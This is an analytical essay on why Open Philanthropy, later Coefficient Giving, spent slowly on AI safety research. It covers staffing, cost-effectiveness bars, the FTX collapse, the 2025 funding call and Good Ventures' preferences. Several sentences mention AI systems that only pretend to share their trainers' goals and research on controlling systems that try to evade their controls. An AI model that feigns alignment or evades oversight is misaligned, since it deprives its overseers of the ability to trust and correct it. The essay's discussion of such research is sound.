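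A reader of Muehlhauser's post made much the same argument. He wrote that when there is plenty of money and few strong applicants, the value of another grantmaker depends mainly on whether active grantmaking succeeds, which he expected to be very hard. If it usually fails, he argued, some grantmakers would do more good by leaving to run projects themselves. Another reader, who had done some work helping others start organisations, thought that founding one project yourself was usually more effective than getting other people to found a couple, saying that it is hard to pass on a vision and that the most talented people are often already doing something as good. Cotra had a similar problem when she tried to hire people to carry out a plan that was still mostly in her head.

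Muehlhauser reported strong success so far. He accepted that founders were scarce too, but said that staff could find more by searching longer. He also said that much of the success had come from people outside their usual circles. This matters because in 2021 he had explained the bottlenecks by pointing to how few people shared Open Philanthropy's concerns. But he named no organisation that his team had started in this way. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive results he knew of were too sensitive to publish.

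The public examples of active grantmaking are suggestive but few. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues said that a grantmaker worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security, and that Heron started programmes to address them. In his 2026 letter, Berger pointed to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that the donor Ed Scott helped to start. He said new grantees can achieve more in the long run, and for that reason he was willing to let AI giving grow more slowly in 2026. His fullest example of an early grant that paid off is MATS, but the students thought of that programme themselves, so it is not a case of active grantmaking.

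The evidence is better for a milder version, in which staff describe the work they want and invite researchers to propose it. By March 2025, according to Berger, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks Open Philanthropy had funded. The 200 technical grants of 2025 also show that staff effort can bring in proposals. But most people who answer such a call already do research, and persuading someone to leave a job and found an organisation is harder. Neither Muehlhauser nor Berger said how many founders staff had approached, how much time they had spent or how many of the new organisations had failed, so readers cannot judge from their accounts how often such persuasion succeeds.

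Open Philanthropy was short of staff in 2023 regardless of this. Cotra had no time to read applications, so she could not run an open call and could not know how many good technical projects there were.

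## Did a high bar or a misjudgement hold spending back?

Even with enough grantmakers, Open Philanthropy would have turned down many of the projects they examined, because it refused to lower its cost-effectiveness bar to spend faster. The donors keep any money they don't grant, so a project clears the bar only if it would do more good than the best other use of that money, including a grant made years later.

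### The last dollar

Staff compared grants with the "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant that Tuna and Moskovitz would make before their money ran out. If a project today would do less good than that grant, the donors should save the money. In an early statement on when to give, Open Philanthropy guessed that its last dollar would do more good than an immediate gift to GiveWell's top charities. It called the guess "very tentative, unstable" and had changed its mind since the year before.

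Cotra worked on the longtermist version of this question. In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, she wrote that she was trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In a podcast interview the same month, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), she said that staff were fairly confident they could spend the donors' whole fortune well on present-day problems, and she wanted to know whether the same was true for the long-term future. She looked at research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could absorb very large sums, and estimated that it would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point taken off existential risk. She considered this a conservative floor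 on cost-effectiveness and thought that AI work was more cost-effective.

By that estimate, a $1 million grant would be as cost-effective as the last dollar if it lowered existential risk by one in 200 million. Anyone who thinks a research group could realistically help prevent a catastrophe would probably expect it to have a larger effect than that. If grantmakers turned such groups away, either they applied a bar far higher than Cotra's floor or they had other reasons, such as fear of doing harm.

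Staff time was one such reason. When a reader asked why more people did not get funding for AI safety, Cotra replied that assessing an early-career applicant could take a lot of work for a small grant, so grantmakers preferred investigations that might lead to larger grants. A small project could therefore lose out because it offered poor value for the staff time needed to assess it, even if it offered excellent value per dollar.

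Cotra also told 80,000 Hours that the longtermist side used numerical estimates much less than the side working on present-day problems. In his March 2024 review, Berger said the global health bar required each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. He gave no figure for AI, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the AI bar moved.

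In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing in clear and direct ways* (July 2021), Berger said the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money." He ran the global health side and was making the case for it, but as co-chief executive he was in a position to know. If he was right, the size of the budget did not limit longtermist grants in 2021. His remark doesn't show whether good projects were missing or whether staff had seen them and judged them too weak.

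### Less money and a higher bar

The budget became a real limit in 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half that year, largely because the price of Meta shares dropped. FTX and its Future Fund collapsed in November. Staff had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, then lifted the pause early in 2023 and set a higher bar. By March 2024, according to Berger, assets had recovered half of their losses, to about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021.

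Berger explained the effect of FTX's collapse with an assumption about diminishing returns. Where staff have no clear data, they assume that the total good done in a field grows with the logarithm of its funding. The good done by the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's funding, so halving the funding doubles it. Staff thought the collapse had cut expected future funding by more than half, so they expected the next dollar to do more than twice as much good.

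A funder can raise its bar without spending less. Suppose that two funders each plan to give $100 million, and one of them disappears. The remaining funder can drop its weakest projects and support the best ones that the other had planned to fund. Its least valuable grant is then twice as good as before, but it still gives $100 million. It has to give less only if its own capital has shrunk. The fall in assets is therefore a better explanation for restraint in 2023 than the loss of FTX, which was a reason to move money from other causes to work on catastrophic risks. In its internal review, Open Philanthropy also concluded that money should move in that direction.

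Berger's description of the two portfolios also suggests that the bar explains little of the low spending on AI. He wrote that global health projects cluster near the bar, while projects on catastrophic risks are spread widely above and below it. For example, if five global health projects are worth between 1.0 and 1.2 times the bar, raising it by a quarter excludes all five. If five AI projects are worth 10, 6, 3, 0.3 and 0.1 times the bar, the same increase excludes none of the three that passed before.

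Some earlier grants fell below the new bar. Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, during the FTX period, and Berger wrote that the purchase would no longer meet it. He regretted the damage to other people's reputations but did not think missing a later bar was a big problem in itself. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after expected funding has halved, the funder had not been spending aggressively enough.

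The review ended with a plan to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years, but only if staff found enough grants that met the higher bar. Berger estimated that the set of fundable projects above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year, a rate at which it would more than triple in three years. If spending had only doubled in that time, staff would have been funding a shrinking share of the projects they considered good enough. Berger warned that the growth might be slowing. His estimate also depended on which projects staff had noticed, and in technical research Cotra had been too busy to look widely.

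### The cost of waiting

The logarithm and the growth rate both leave out the possibility that saved money will arrive too late. If savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation, later grants are as good as present ones, and money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, the choice depends on how likely that arrival is each year. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate was at least a 10 percent chance within 20 years, or about 0.5 percent a year at the minimum. At that rate, $1 million saved for one year would be worth about $1,045,000 in expectation, so waiting would be better. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the same savings would be worth $945,000 after one year and about $570,000 after ten. Saving was defensible on Open Philanthropy's minimum estimate in 2016, but it loses expected value for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

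Money might still be useful at that point. Tristan Cook, who worked on a model of when to spend on AI safety, allowed for a "fire alarm", a warning after which funders could spend their remaining money, possibly more effectively than before. He still guessed that funders should give more aggressively. He acknowledged that the model left out labour and had a subtle flaw in how it handled the period after the warning.

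The philosopher William MacAskill's case for saving prompted a similar dispute in 2026. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill still wanted donors to take the good opportunities available now, which he put at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A critic called this far too low, citing the $20 billion that he expected the 2026 American elections to cost. He suggested giving $100 million to a programme that lets other people choose the grants. These examples show that a donor can spend quickly, but not whether the money would do more good than a grant made later.

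### Berger's verdict on 2024

In March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and that this rate was "too slow". He said the organization should have expanded earlier and was "now playing catchup". He attributed the delay to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and to disappointing returns from past spending on technical safety. He thought that staff had not revised their view of those returns fast enough as AI advanced.

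That second reason, a mistake about what research could achieve, would have kept spending down even with a sensible bar and a full staff. Suppose a project is worth 1.5 times the bar, but the grantmaker judges by older results and credits it with half its true value. The project then scores 0.75 times the bar and fails, which looks to the grantmaker like a shortage of good projects.

Disappointment with the earlier work was understandable, because before models became capable enough, researchers often had to reason about dangers they could not observe. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that newer models let researchers study concrete examples of long-predicted problems, such as systems that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. But Berger already saw the appeal of such experiments in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that safety work on current systems was "awesome" and that Cotra hoped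 to find and fund more people to do it.

Berger's expectations about AI probably helped hold spending back. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he recalled that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and that he had been much less accurate than people who predicted that very powerful AI would arrive soon. A chief executive who expects a slowdown has less reason to hurry or to think that safety experiments are about to become more valuable.

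In March 2024, Berger described a similar habit in another programme. Open Philanthropy first considered working on lead poisoning in 2019 but took years to start serious work. Each decision to wait for more information had seemed reasonable, but together they added up to a "painfully long delay". He concluded that staff should act on the best opportunities in front of them, even at the risk of having to cut back. He later judged that technical safety spending that year was also too slow.

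### The 2025 call as a test

If caution and lack of staff had held technical research back, a larger team that openly asked for proposals should have been able to spend much more. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, including ways to provoke bad behaviour in models and methods for reading their internal workings. Researchers could apply for anything from credits for experiments on existing models to the first funding for a new organisation. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and staff expected to reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and "substantially more" if the applications were good enough.

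By Coefficient Giving's count, technical safety giving then more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million a year later. Adding the call's planned $40 million to the 2024 total would have brought it to only $86 million, so either the call spent far more than planned or other technical safety giving also grew a great deal.

Better opportunities explain part of the rise. According to Coefficient Giving, its technical team saw in early 2025 that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research and that progress now depended mainly on funding and talent. For most of the previous decade, staff had said the field did not lack money. But the increase was probably too sudden to come from better projects alone. At Berger's growth rate of 50 percent a year, $46 million would have become $69 million in 2025 and taken about three years to reach $157 million. His rate applied to the GCR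 portfolio, and technical research may have grown faster than the rest of it, though he had also said that growth might be slowing.

More staff and the changed approval process help explain the speed. The 2024 total was low partly because Cotra had run the programme almost alone and then taken four months off, so some of the growth in 2025 was a recovery from an unusually weak year. Open Philanthropy may still have been too cautious, since it could have built a team and opened a broad call earlier if its leaders had valued the research more.

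The approval change could also have let weaker projects through, though faster approval doesn't have to mean a lower standard. The call set a high bar for a few topics, such as entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people. Lowering the bar could even have been the right decision. If the donors want to give their money away sooner, or if money might lose its value when powerful AI arrives, the last dollar they spend does less good, so more projects should clear the bar. Berger's 2026 letter doesn't give the share of applications that staff accepted or compare their ratings of the 2025 grants with those of older ones, either of which would help show whether the bar fell.

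The letter does not assess the results of the 2025 grants either, and many of those projects would have had little time to produce any. While the call was open, Berger wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the expansion would turn out. Evidence about older grants is more encouraging. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that evaluators check new models before release using two sets of tests the organization funded, Cybench for hacking ability and LAB-Bench for biology. The organization also funded Redwood Research, which developed ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade their controls, and the British government's AI Security Institute now works on the same problem.

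These successes suggest that the earlier returns, at least on the best grants, were better than Berger's disappointment implies. But Coefficient Giving chose the examples to persuade other donors to join it, so they are weak evidence about the average grant. Open Philanthropy could probably have spent more on technical safety in 2024, but the evidence that the extra grants of 2025 were worth making is still mostly its own judgement.

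### What Good Ventures would not fund

The donors' preferences also affected what staff could fund. Tuna and Moskovitz had taken a larger part in decisions since 2023. Berger welcomed this in his 2024 review and thought they still deferred to staff appropriately.

A year later, Berger wrote that it was "clearly less true than in the past" that grants across causes followed the leadership's unconstrained recommendations. He was referring to all of Open Philanthropy's donors, but Good Ventures still supplied about 85 percent of the money. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said that Good Ventures sometimes chose not to pursue AI safety opportunities that staff considered outstanding, such as certain conservative policy groups. These projects had met the staff's bar, and Good Ventures did not fund them for a different reason.

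According to the same post, staff could typically offer outside donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable ones Good Ventures was making. This means money was not going where staff thought it would do the most good. Some of the gap would exist whatever Good Ventures decided, because a group that works on European policy benefits from having European donors. Many grantees also want most of their income to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The rest of the gap comes from good projects that Good Ventures declined. Because the post was an appeal for new donors, Open Philanthropy had a reason to choose a generous estimate, but it also had to admit that its main funder was passing over some of its best recommendations.

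The couple also influenced the pace, because they wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Berger reported in March 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending this required. He called it an open question whether staff should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of AI, and said much depended on whether they could find projects that could use the money quickly and well. So nearly a decade after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, the couple's goal of giving within their lifetimes still set the overall pace. By March 2026, Berger was describing Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate" in Coefficient Giving's yearly letter.
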